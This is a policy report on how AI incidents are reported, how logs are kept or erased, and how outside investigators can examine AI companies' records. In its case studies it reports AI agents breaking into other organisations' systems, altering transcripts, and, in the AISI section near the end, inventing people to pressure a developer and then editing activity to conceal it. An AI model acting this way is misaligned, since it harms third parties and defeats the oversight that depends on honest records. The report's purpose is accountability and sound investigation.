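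A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, defines "undue delay" in days. Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reports should also include the chain of events and an analysis of the causes, so they would give officials a far better record than California's form.

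It is debatable whether these rules covered the July attack. Most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. A European regulator could reasonably have asked for a report on the agents that ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about one in twenty of the attacking agents did.

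### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the Hugging Face attack raises the same doubts under all three. New York's deadline is shorter. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments agreed, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

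| Rule | Latest deadline | Counted from | Applies now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Discovery | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Company's own determination | From January 2027 |
| EU, Article 73 | 15, 10 or 2 days | Awareness of the incident | In practice, from December 2027 |
| EU, Article 55 with the code | 15, 10, 5 or 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | Yes |

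New York's 72-hour deadline may not bring in reports any sooner than California's 15-day deadline. The countdown starts only after a company determines that a model's conduct was deceptive and increased the risk of catastrophe, which can take weeks.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but older laws can require some disclosures. California, for example, requires companies to disclose data breaches, but that duty falls on the company that was hacked, not on the developer whose model did the hacking. On 24 September, 25 state attorneys general urged Congress to create a federal system in which investigators would have direct access to companies' records and publish their findings. OpenAI also wants federal reporting rules, though Lehane wrote that the company was still working out which incidents those rules should cover.

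### What older industries learned

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of the nine had official systems or other reporting channels besides independent databases, which AI mostly relies on.

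A reporting system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or help the authorities punish them, but Wei and Heim found that few systems do both. People will not voluntarily report their own mistakes to an agency that may fine them, so Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each purpose.

Aviation has gone furthest in this direction. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes for groups of workers ranging from pilots to airport staff. Pilots and controllers can also report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the reports in a searchable database. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days.

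SB 53 mixes the two purposes. Reports go to an emergency agency, but that agency may pass them to other parts of the state government, and the Attorney General enforces the law. After November's lawsuit, lawyers would probably advise a developer to keep its "short and plain statement" very short. To reassure companies, the European Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in it.

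Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, because people can learn much the same from an event that could have caused harm as from one that did. SB 53 covers near misses only if a model deceives its developer, and the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. Neither would cover Claude Mythos Preview's blocked attempt to post a comment on GitHub, for example. Reporting every such attempt within days would be impractical, since an AI monitor can flag thousands. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, which could give totals and a few typical cases. Large developers could include these in the summaries that SB 53 already requires them to send the state, which cover their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

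Collecting reports from more than one kind of witness also helps. A study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which Wei and Heim cite, estimated that 91% of the collisions were reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added details to another 7%. In AI, the developer's employees are the people most likely to know about an unreported incident.

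SB 53 gives special protection to employees who report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing the group. "Illusion" is too strong, because other employees keep their existing right to report violations. The gap is in protection for reporting conduct that is alarming but legal. If the July attack did not have to be reported, an engineer outside the safety team who told the state about the altered transcripts might have had no violation to point to, and so little protection.

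### Should the public see the reports?

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal risk assessments and employees' reports from California's public records law. Members of the public can also report incidents through the state's portal, described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, and those submissions are confidential. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

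The legislature's stated reason is that publishing reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is convincing in the short term. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and describing it publicly before anyone had fixed it would have helped other attackers. Confidentiality should also make companies more candid, for the same reasons that led aviation to remove names from reports. McGregor's warning that opposing lawyers look for written accounts of harm applies even more to public reports than to internal ones.

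The drawback of confidential reports is that nobody outside the government can compare them with other evidence. Because both accounts were public, readers could notice that OpenAI described the tampering differently from METR's investigators. An official with only OpenAI's version would have had no reason to question it. Hugging Face's public announcement also prompted OpenAI to ask questions before OpenAI knew of its own part in the attack. If both companies had reported only to a government office, someone there would have had to connect the two reports.

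That requires staff who understand the reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that information is of little use in a state agency with limited authority, and they object that some state laws restrict sharing companies' internal risk assessments even with people who could act on them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California still has to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

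Keeping reports confidential is easier to justify for a few months than forever. Attackers gain little from a flaw that everyone has fixed, and saving a company from embarrassment is not a security reason for secrecy. SB 53 sets no date for making reports public, but from 1 January 2027 the Office must produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor, with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports.

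The summaries may contain very little because so few companies train models of this size. Any useful description of an incident in which 700 agents attacked another company would identify OpenAI, so an official protecting anonymity would have to leave most of it out. A count of incidents would still be informative. If the first summary contains none, legislators will know that no incidents met the definition in a year when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems.

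The Office could let outsiders check more without revealing the reports' contents by publishing the date and a hash of each report on the day it arrives. Readers could then confirm how many reports the Office had received and, if one became public, that nobody had rewritten it. A report with four short answers might be easy to guess from its hash, so the Office would have to add random text before hashing it. Publishing hashes would not reveal an incident that a company had decided not to report.

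## How long must logs be kept, and how can private data be protected?

A report to a regulator is of little use if the company has already deleted the logs that support it. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping some logs, but privacy law often favours deleting them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the Act deal with logs, and they cover only high-risk systems, such as certain tools for hiring or policing. Article 12 covers how companies build these systems, which must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logged events must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

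The article lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. These systems handle some of the most sensitive personal data, and they must be able to log when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

The other two articles cover how long logs must be kept. Article 19, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, applies to the provider, which supplies the system. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* applies to the deployer, which uses it. Both must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise.

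An employer whose hiring tool runs on the supplier's servers may not control any logs. Flux Point Studios, in a vendor's guide to Article 12, warns that an AI system often remains in use after the contract with the company that keeps its logs has ended. Article 18 of the Act separately requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. Five years after an incident, an investigator might therefore find documentation of how the logging was supposed to work but no logs.

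Article 12 will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

### Do the logs have to be tamper-evident?

Article 12 doesn't mention tampering, integrity or signatures, and neither do the two rules on keeping logs. A text file that any administrator can edit could satisfy the wording. Companies that sell logging tools still often present cryptography as the way to comply with Article 12. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, for example, offers "immutable audit traces" with hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures, which are useful features.

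Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator could reasonably decide that an editable file is not good enough for a police system. That would be an interpretation, though, and customers shouldn't assume that the article itself rules out editable files.

Two unfinished standards add some detail. National standards bodies voted on a draft of the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, between November 2025 and February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, systems should log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions under the draft, with details of any errors. Companies should store logs long term only if a law or regulation requires it, with secure backups, and should decide who may read, write or delete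 them. They may share logs only with outsiders who can guarantee the logs' confidentiality, integrity and availability. VDE's summary mentions no hash chain or other specific way to prove integrity.

The European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to the international one. In its May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the clauses on storage, retention, log protection and privacy total less than a page, which leaves little room for detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. The European standard matters more legally because companies that follow it are meant to be presumed to comply with the Act.

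### Is six months long enough?

Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for about two months, so a rule requiring logs to be kept for six months would have preserved the evidence. But Anthropic did not find the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August. If it had deleted transcripts after six months, the transcript of the break-in would have been gone by the end of July. The AI Act's rules on logs would probably not have applied to either case, since neither involved a high-risk use as the Act defines it.

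Keeping logs for six months is even less suitable for harm that builds up slowly. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants, a year might pass before anyone notices a pattern, and by then the employer could lawfully have deleted the first six months of logs.

### Reasons to delete

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. It also lets people demand erasure in many circumstances, with exceptions for legal duties and claims. The AI Act leaves these rules in force, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and data protection law explicitly overrides the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs where the two conflict.

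Article 26 itself requires some deletion. If the police use biometric identification to search for a suspect and a judge then refuses permission, the police must delete the personal data linked to that use. But they must also document every use in the police file, so a record that the search happened should survive.

Logs can also contain trade secrets, such as a company's code or its instructions to a model, and they are attractive to thieves. Some of the July transcripts must have contained working passwords and details of a software flaw that nobody had yet fixed. OpenAI says in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it plans to encrypt chats so that even the company cannot read them. That would protect users from hackers, but an investigator would need the user's help to read a chat.

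Cost is a weaker reason. A million agent runs of ten million tokens each would produce about 45 terabytes of plain text. Storing that text at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month would cost $900 a month, which is trivial for a company that can afford to run that many agents. Storing copies of the agents' whole computing environments would cost far more, as would searching all that text.

### The New York Times and the deleted chats

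In a New York copyright case, a court wanted logs that users expected OpenAI to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles, and other publishers joined later. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work. But OpenAI had told users that it would permanently remove deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons.

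In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

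OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. It also did not cover businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers. If an agent misbehaves under such an agreement, the only transcript is whatever the business kept.

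In June, OpenAI (2025) objected that the order threatened the privacy rights of hundreds of millions of people. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. He could uphold the order without proof of this, but if he was right, the chats that users keep are not a representative sample. The same problem would arise with people who use agents for something they want to hide.

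The two sides then negotiated an end to the order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 website domains the publishers had listed.

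OpenAI says the data it still holds comes from April to September 2025. Users had presumably deleted the April chats less than 30 days before the order arrived.

The dispute has since moved to older chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards the judges relied on: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, identifying details were removed, and a court order restricted use of the data. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, also with identifying details removed. *Chat GPT Is Eating the World* (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, quotes the ruling.

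On 9 July, the publishers asked for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats or made them unsearchable by compressing them, and that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They also allege that OpenAI made the 20 million chats "unusable" with about 19 billion automatic redactions, or roughly 950 per chat.

These are one side's allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson called them "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). Wang told the parties to propose a schedule for arguing the motion (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times*, 2026). As of 2 November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright question (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government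 included, against New York Times*, 2026).

To prepare for such orders, companies can build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products, as Maatman, Donoho and Ryan advise in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. A company that can do this is much better placed to persuade a judge not to make it keep everyone's data.

### Erasing the content but keeping the entry

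Removing an entry from a permanent log breaks its hash chain. The usual solution is to keep only a hash of the content in the log and store the content itself elsewhere, where the company can erase it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' flight recorder does this.

An ordinary hash is not safe enough for this. Suppose the insurance broker's log contains the hash of a customer's ten-digit phone number. There are at most ten billion such numbers. A good graphics card can calculate more than a billion hashes a second, so it could try them all in under ten seconds and find the one that matches. Even if the broker erased the number from its files, someone with the log could still recover it.

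The broker can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number, before hashing:

hash = H(salt ‖ phone number)

It stores the salt with the phone number, outside the log, and erases both together. A 128-bit salt has 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible values for every phone number.

| What the attacker has | Combinations to try | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| Unsalted hash | 10^10 | 10 seconds |
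| Salted hash and the salt | 10^10 | 10 seconds |
| Salted hash only | 3.4 × 10^48 | About 10^32 years |

The second row is easy to overlook. A salt protects short, predictable data only while the salt is secret, so a copy of it left in a backup undoes the erasure. One remedy is to encrypt each customer's content and salts with a separate key, and destroy that key when the customer asks for erasure. The customer's data in the backups is then unreadable, unless the backups also contain the key. Each entry also needs its own salt, because a shared salt would have to be kept for the other entries.

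After the erasure, the broker can still prove that entry 3 existed, that it came between entries 2 and 4, and that nobody has replaced its hash. But it can no longer prove what the entry contained. Even if the customer finds an old copy of the content, nobody can check it against the log without the salt. The broker could give her the content and the salt before erasing its own copies, so that she could use them as evidence later.

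### Publishing part of a transcript

The same method lets a company hide part of an entry without asking readers to trust the rest. Suppose the broker gives each field its own salt and hash, joins the four results and hashes them again to get the value in the permanent log. It later publishes the entry without the customer's name. (The hashes here are invented and shortened.)

| Field | What the reader receives | Field's hash |
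|---|---|---|
| Time | "14:07" and its salt | 4c1d, calculated by the reader |
| Action | "delete" and its salt | e902, calculated by the reader |
| Customer | Only the hash | 77ab, supplied by the broker |
| Instruction | "Do not delete customer files" and its salt | 1f36, calculated by the reader |

The reader joins 4c1d, e902, 77ab and 1f36 in order, hashes the result and compares this final hash with the log. If the broker had changed "delete" to "open", the second hash would differ and the final hash would not match. The name stays hidden because the reader never receives its salt.

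Redaction is harder with an agent's written reasoning, where a name can appear anywhere in the text. The company has to divide the text into pieces when it writes the log, before anyone knows what will need hiding. Hashing each sentence separately takes little extra storage, but hiding one name then means hiding the whole sentence. Hashing each word allows precise redaction, but the 16-byte salts would take up more than twice as much space as the words. Hashing by sentence is probably a sensible compromise for most transcripts.

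Readers also can't tell whether the company had a good reason to hide something. If OpenAI's chats had been hashed this way, the publishers could have checked that the visible words were unchanged, but not whether the redactions covered users' names or passages from newspaper articles. A court could appoint a neutral expert to examine a random sample of the hidden pieces, using their salts to confirm that they were genuine. If the expert checked 300 and found that OpenAI had been right to hide them all, the court could use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the redactions were improper.

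### What erasure destroys

A hash can't show what an agent did or why. Once the content is gone, investigators can't search it with a better AI reader or use it to answer a question nobody thought of at the time. They also can't restart a model from a point in the transcript, which Anthropic did with the Claude incidents.

The broker can avoid some of this loss. When it erases a customer's details, it can keep the agent's commands, the model version and the instructions, provided that they don't identify her. It should also log the date of the erasure, who carried it out and the legal reason, because otherwise an investigator can't tell a lawful erasure from a cover-up. Transcripts flagged by a monitor should be kept longer than the rest, though this wouldn't have saved the January transcript, which nobody had flagged.

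### Is the remaining hash personal data?

The GDPR covers information about anyone who can be identified by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. It clearly covers an unsalted hash of a phone number, since someone can recover the number from it in seconds. It should also cover a salted hash while the broker keeps the salt and the number, because the broker can still link the hash to the customer.

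If the broker has erased both, there is a good argument that the hash is no longer personal data. A longer salt strengthens the argument. With a random 256-bit salt and a 256-bit hash, about 63% of all possible phone numbers would have at least one salt that produced the same hash, so even unlimited computing power could do little to narrow down the number. A regulator might still disagree, particularly if a copy of the salt could exist.

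The rest of the entry may identify the customer more easily than the hash does. If the log shows that the agent deleted a file called "Smith_J_claim.pdf" at 14:07, she is identifiable no matter how well the broker salted her phone number. File names, account names and network addresses also need to go in the erasable store.

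## What can outside investigators establish when the company holds the records?

A company that keeps every log can still control what outsiders learn, because it chooses what to show them. Regulators and courts faced this problem with self-driving cars before it arose with AI agents.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The car's cameras recorded the whole incident.

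Cruise staff met several government agencies the next day, mostly by video call. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, they meant to play the full video and rely on it instead of describing what happened. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise had also shown journalists a clip that ended before the dragging, and its first written reports to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, omitted it.

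Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead them. Federal prosecutors were harsher. In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 in return for a deferred prosecution. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete reports, and California's utilities regulator fined it $112,500. Quinn Emanuel and the prosecutors were examining partly different conduct, but their conclusions probably also differed because Cruise was paying Quinn Emanuel.

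Nobody had altered the video. Any official with a copy could have found the dragging in a minute.

### The data on the Tesla's chip

The families in *Benavides v. Tesla* had a harder task, because Tesla told them the evidence they wanted was missing. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The Tesla hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

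The Model S had sent Tesla video and sensor data within minutes of the crash. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have it. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the plaintiffs then hired a self-described hacker, who recovered the data from a chip in the wrecked car. Tesla later said in court that a copy had been on its servers all along. The plaintiffs alleged deliberate concealment, but Tesla denied hiding anything and said it had not realised that it had the data.

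In August 2025, a jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and the driver two-thirds. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The jury's findings concerned the car's design and warnings, so they do not establish whether Tesla hid the data. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame and said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

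The plaintiffs could contradict Tesla only because they had access to the wreck. When an agent runs on its developer's servers, the nearest equivalent is whatever evidence it left on other people's systems, such as the log that Hugging Face kept in July.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR's staff had six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates the investigation covered and excluded the training of its models. Anthropic has promised METR more access and time to investigate the four break-ins by Claude models. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

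Access to other periods matters because a company that picks the dates can leave out the first signs of trouble, even without meaning to.

In July, METR set out what independent investigators need to find the root causes of AI misconduct. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search the training data with AI classifiers. For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like developers to retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the misconduct goes away. Transcripts can show what an agent did, but investigators need the models and the data to find out whether training taught it to do so. METR expects a full investigation to last weeks or months.

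METR appears to have published nothing on the four incidents by 23 November 2026. Its *Updates* page listed no report on them that day, but this is weak evidence because the page omits some of METR's main research.

METR's other work at Anthropic gives some idea of what readers can expect. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". One result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that this had happened, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

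An earlier review had much worse formal terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report, so it had far less to redact. The number of redactions is therefore a poor guide to a company's openness, because a company has less to redact when investigators never see its sensitive files.

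Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra was one of the investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity. She notes that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. The redacted evidence at Anthropic illustrates her point. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert would want to read it.

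### When the tester holds the records

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. This time the transcripts belonged to AISI rather than the developer.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and ran the models with their developers' hacking filters switched off. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the alert.

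It then searched every run using automated scanning and expert readers. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one Mythos 5 run in five therefore went out of bounds. That is not a general rate of misconduct, because the runs influenced one another. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained effort by one agent.

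In that effort, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic had written that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in the company's own four incidents. Both accounts can be true because they concern different runs, but anyone who judged Mythos 5 by those four incidents alone would have missed the concealment.

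AISI was also investigating itself, because it had designed the exercise. Some of its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. AISI disclosed this, and added that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. It also admitted that it had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, criticized this in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, saying, "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI declined the magazine's interview requests.

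AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident, but the scope was still under discussion. AISI also worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there. This protected other users, but it also removed public traces that an outsider could have compared with AISI's transcripts. METR could make that comparison only if GitHub and AISI had kept copies.

AISI held the transcripts but could not explain the agent's behaviour on its own. It could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic, which has the model's weights and training history, later assessed the same runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct severe, and *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the model telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".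 AISI, a government body, had already published the main facts when Anthropic reached this harsh conclusion about its own product.

### How aviation investigates

Air accident investigators also depend on companies, because only the manufacturer fully understands the aircraft. But in air accident investigations, the law decides most of what AI companies now negotiate.

An investigation starts with custody of the evidence. In the United States, an airline must preserve the wreckage, recorders and related records until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes charge of them. The NTSB can also issue subpoenas. At OpenAI, by contrast, METR's investigators had to ask the company to fetch each new set of transcripts.

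Airliners carry one recorder that stores at least 25 hours of flight data and another that stores cockpit sound. Regulators specify what the data recorder must capture (88 measurements on newer American airliners) and how much fire, impact and water both recorders must survive. The Board reads the recorders in its own laboratory.

Manufacturers and airlines take part in US air accident investigations and supply experts, but the National Transportation Safety Board writes the conclusions and controls what participants may disclose. In June 2024, the Board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after a Boeing executive discussed an open case with journalists. METR had the reverse arrangement at OpenAI, where the company could redact METR's report.

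Under international rules, the sole aim of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. American law also bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The police, the regulator and the courts can still pursue the same events with their own evidence.

Finally, the investigators publish their report, with an international target of twelve months. The NTSB also opens a public file of the factual evidence, but it is not allowed to release cockpit sound recordings, only a transcript of the relevant parts.

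These powers do not help with records that do not exist. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it had overwritten the audio of the accident before anyone secured it. Boeing also had no record of its staff removing and refitting the panel at the factory.

### What AI could borrow

A duty to preserve evidence after a serious incident would carry over easily to AI. It would cover the transcripts, the instructions, the exact version of the model and the computing environment, and would need to start when staff first suspect an incident. Custody could carry over too, because an investigator can take a full copy of a transcript without interrupting the company's work, which isn't possible with an engine.

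A standard recorder will take longer to develop because the software that runs agents varies so much. A standard could at least require every record to include basics such as the model's identity and the time of each action, which OpenAI's transcripts lacked.

A data recorder can show that a valve stuck, and engineers can then examine the valve, but a transcript rarely shows the cause of an AI system's misconduct in that sense. To look for it, investigators have to rerun the model and search its training data, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before the final version of a model existed, so outsiders who test only finished models would test too late. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, wants evaluators to work inside companies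 with the same access as employees. Its point about timing holds, although it has an interest in the proposal because it is preparing to do this work itself.

Air crashes are also obvious, so nobody had to search 481 million flights to find out whether one had crashed. An investigator of AI incidents with all the NTSB's legal powers would still need somebody to notice an incident first.

Separating investigation from blame deserves the most caution. It works in aviation because strong regulators assign blame separately. If AI developers received the same protection now, while public authorities have few facts of their own, it could amount to an amnesty. A narrower protection seems better, one that bars courts from using the investigators' conclusions but not the underlying transcripts.

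### Who can withhold what

AI companies' cooperation with outside investigators is still mostly voluntary. The alternatives give control of the records to someone else, but each still leaves some party in control of them.

| Arrangement | What the company can withhold | What others can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Anything, by refusing, narrowing the scope or redacting | Investigators can soften their findings |
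| Regulator's access | Whatever the regulator does not know to ask for | The regulator can keep its findings secret |
| Copies with a third party | Whatever it never deposits | The third party can refuse to release its copies, or lose them |
| Court order | Legally privileged material, and records it says do not exist | The court can seal evidence |

A regulator's powers are most useful when it has specialists to use them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, in some circumstances, access to the models themselves. But the power to demand evidence doesn't guarantee a full account. Cruise's first reports omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, even though the agencies it was dealing with could demand its video.

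Court orders are powerful but slow. The verdict in the Key Largo case came more than six years after the crash. Court orders also require somebody with grounds to sue, and there may be no such person when an agent falsifies a transcript without harming anyone.

Financial regulators have tried a version of the third-party arrangement. American stockbrokers with electronic records once had to appoint an outsider who could access them and give them to the Securities and Exchange Commission if the firm did not. In 2022 the Commission let firms appoint one of their own executives instead, which is more convenient but gives much less protection against a firm that withholds its records.

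For AI transcripts, the third party need not be able to read what it stores. The company could encrypt each transcript and split the key so that any two of three parties can rebuild it. Adi Shamir published the method in 1979. Suppose the key is 40. The company picks a random number, say 7, and calculates points on a straight line:

f(x) = 40 + 7x

It keeps f(1) = 47, gives the regulator f(2) = 54 and gives the depositary, which stores the encrypted files, f(3) = 61. Two points fix a line, so the regulator and the depositary can work out that it rises by 7 at each step and count back from 54 to 40 at x = 0. One point fits a line through every possible key, so neither can open the files alone. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single share gives no hint at all.)

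Under this arrangement, the company could not delete or edit a deposited transcript or veto its release. It could still deposit an incomplete set or a file of nonsense. To detect either problem, the depositary would need a list of runs from another source, such as the computing bills, and would have to open a few random files with the regulator now and then. The scheme also would not protect against a thief who breaks into both the company and the depositary, since their two shares are enough to rebuild the key.

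No such depositary for AI transcripts seems to exist yet. One would be better suited to records of serious incidents and dangerous tests than to ordinary customers' chats, because those chats raise the privacy problems of any large store of personal data.

### The companies' reasons and the investigators' worry

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It described the cuts to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster rivals make AI more dangerous, that is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because almost any informative detail about how a leading company works could help a competitor and so could be withheld for this reason.

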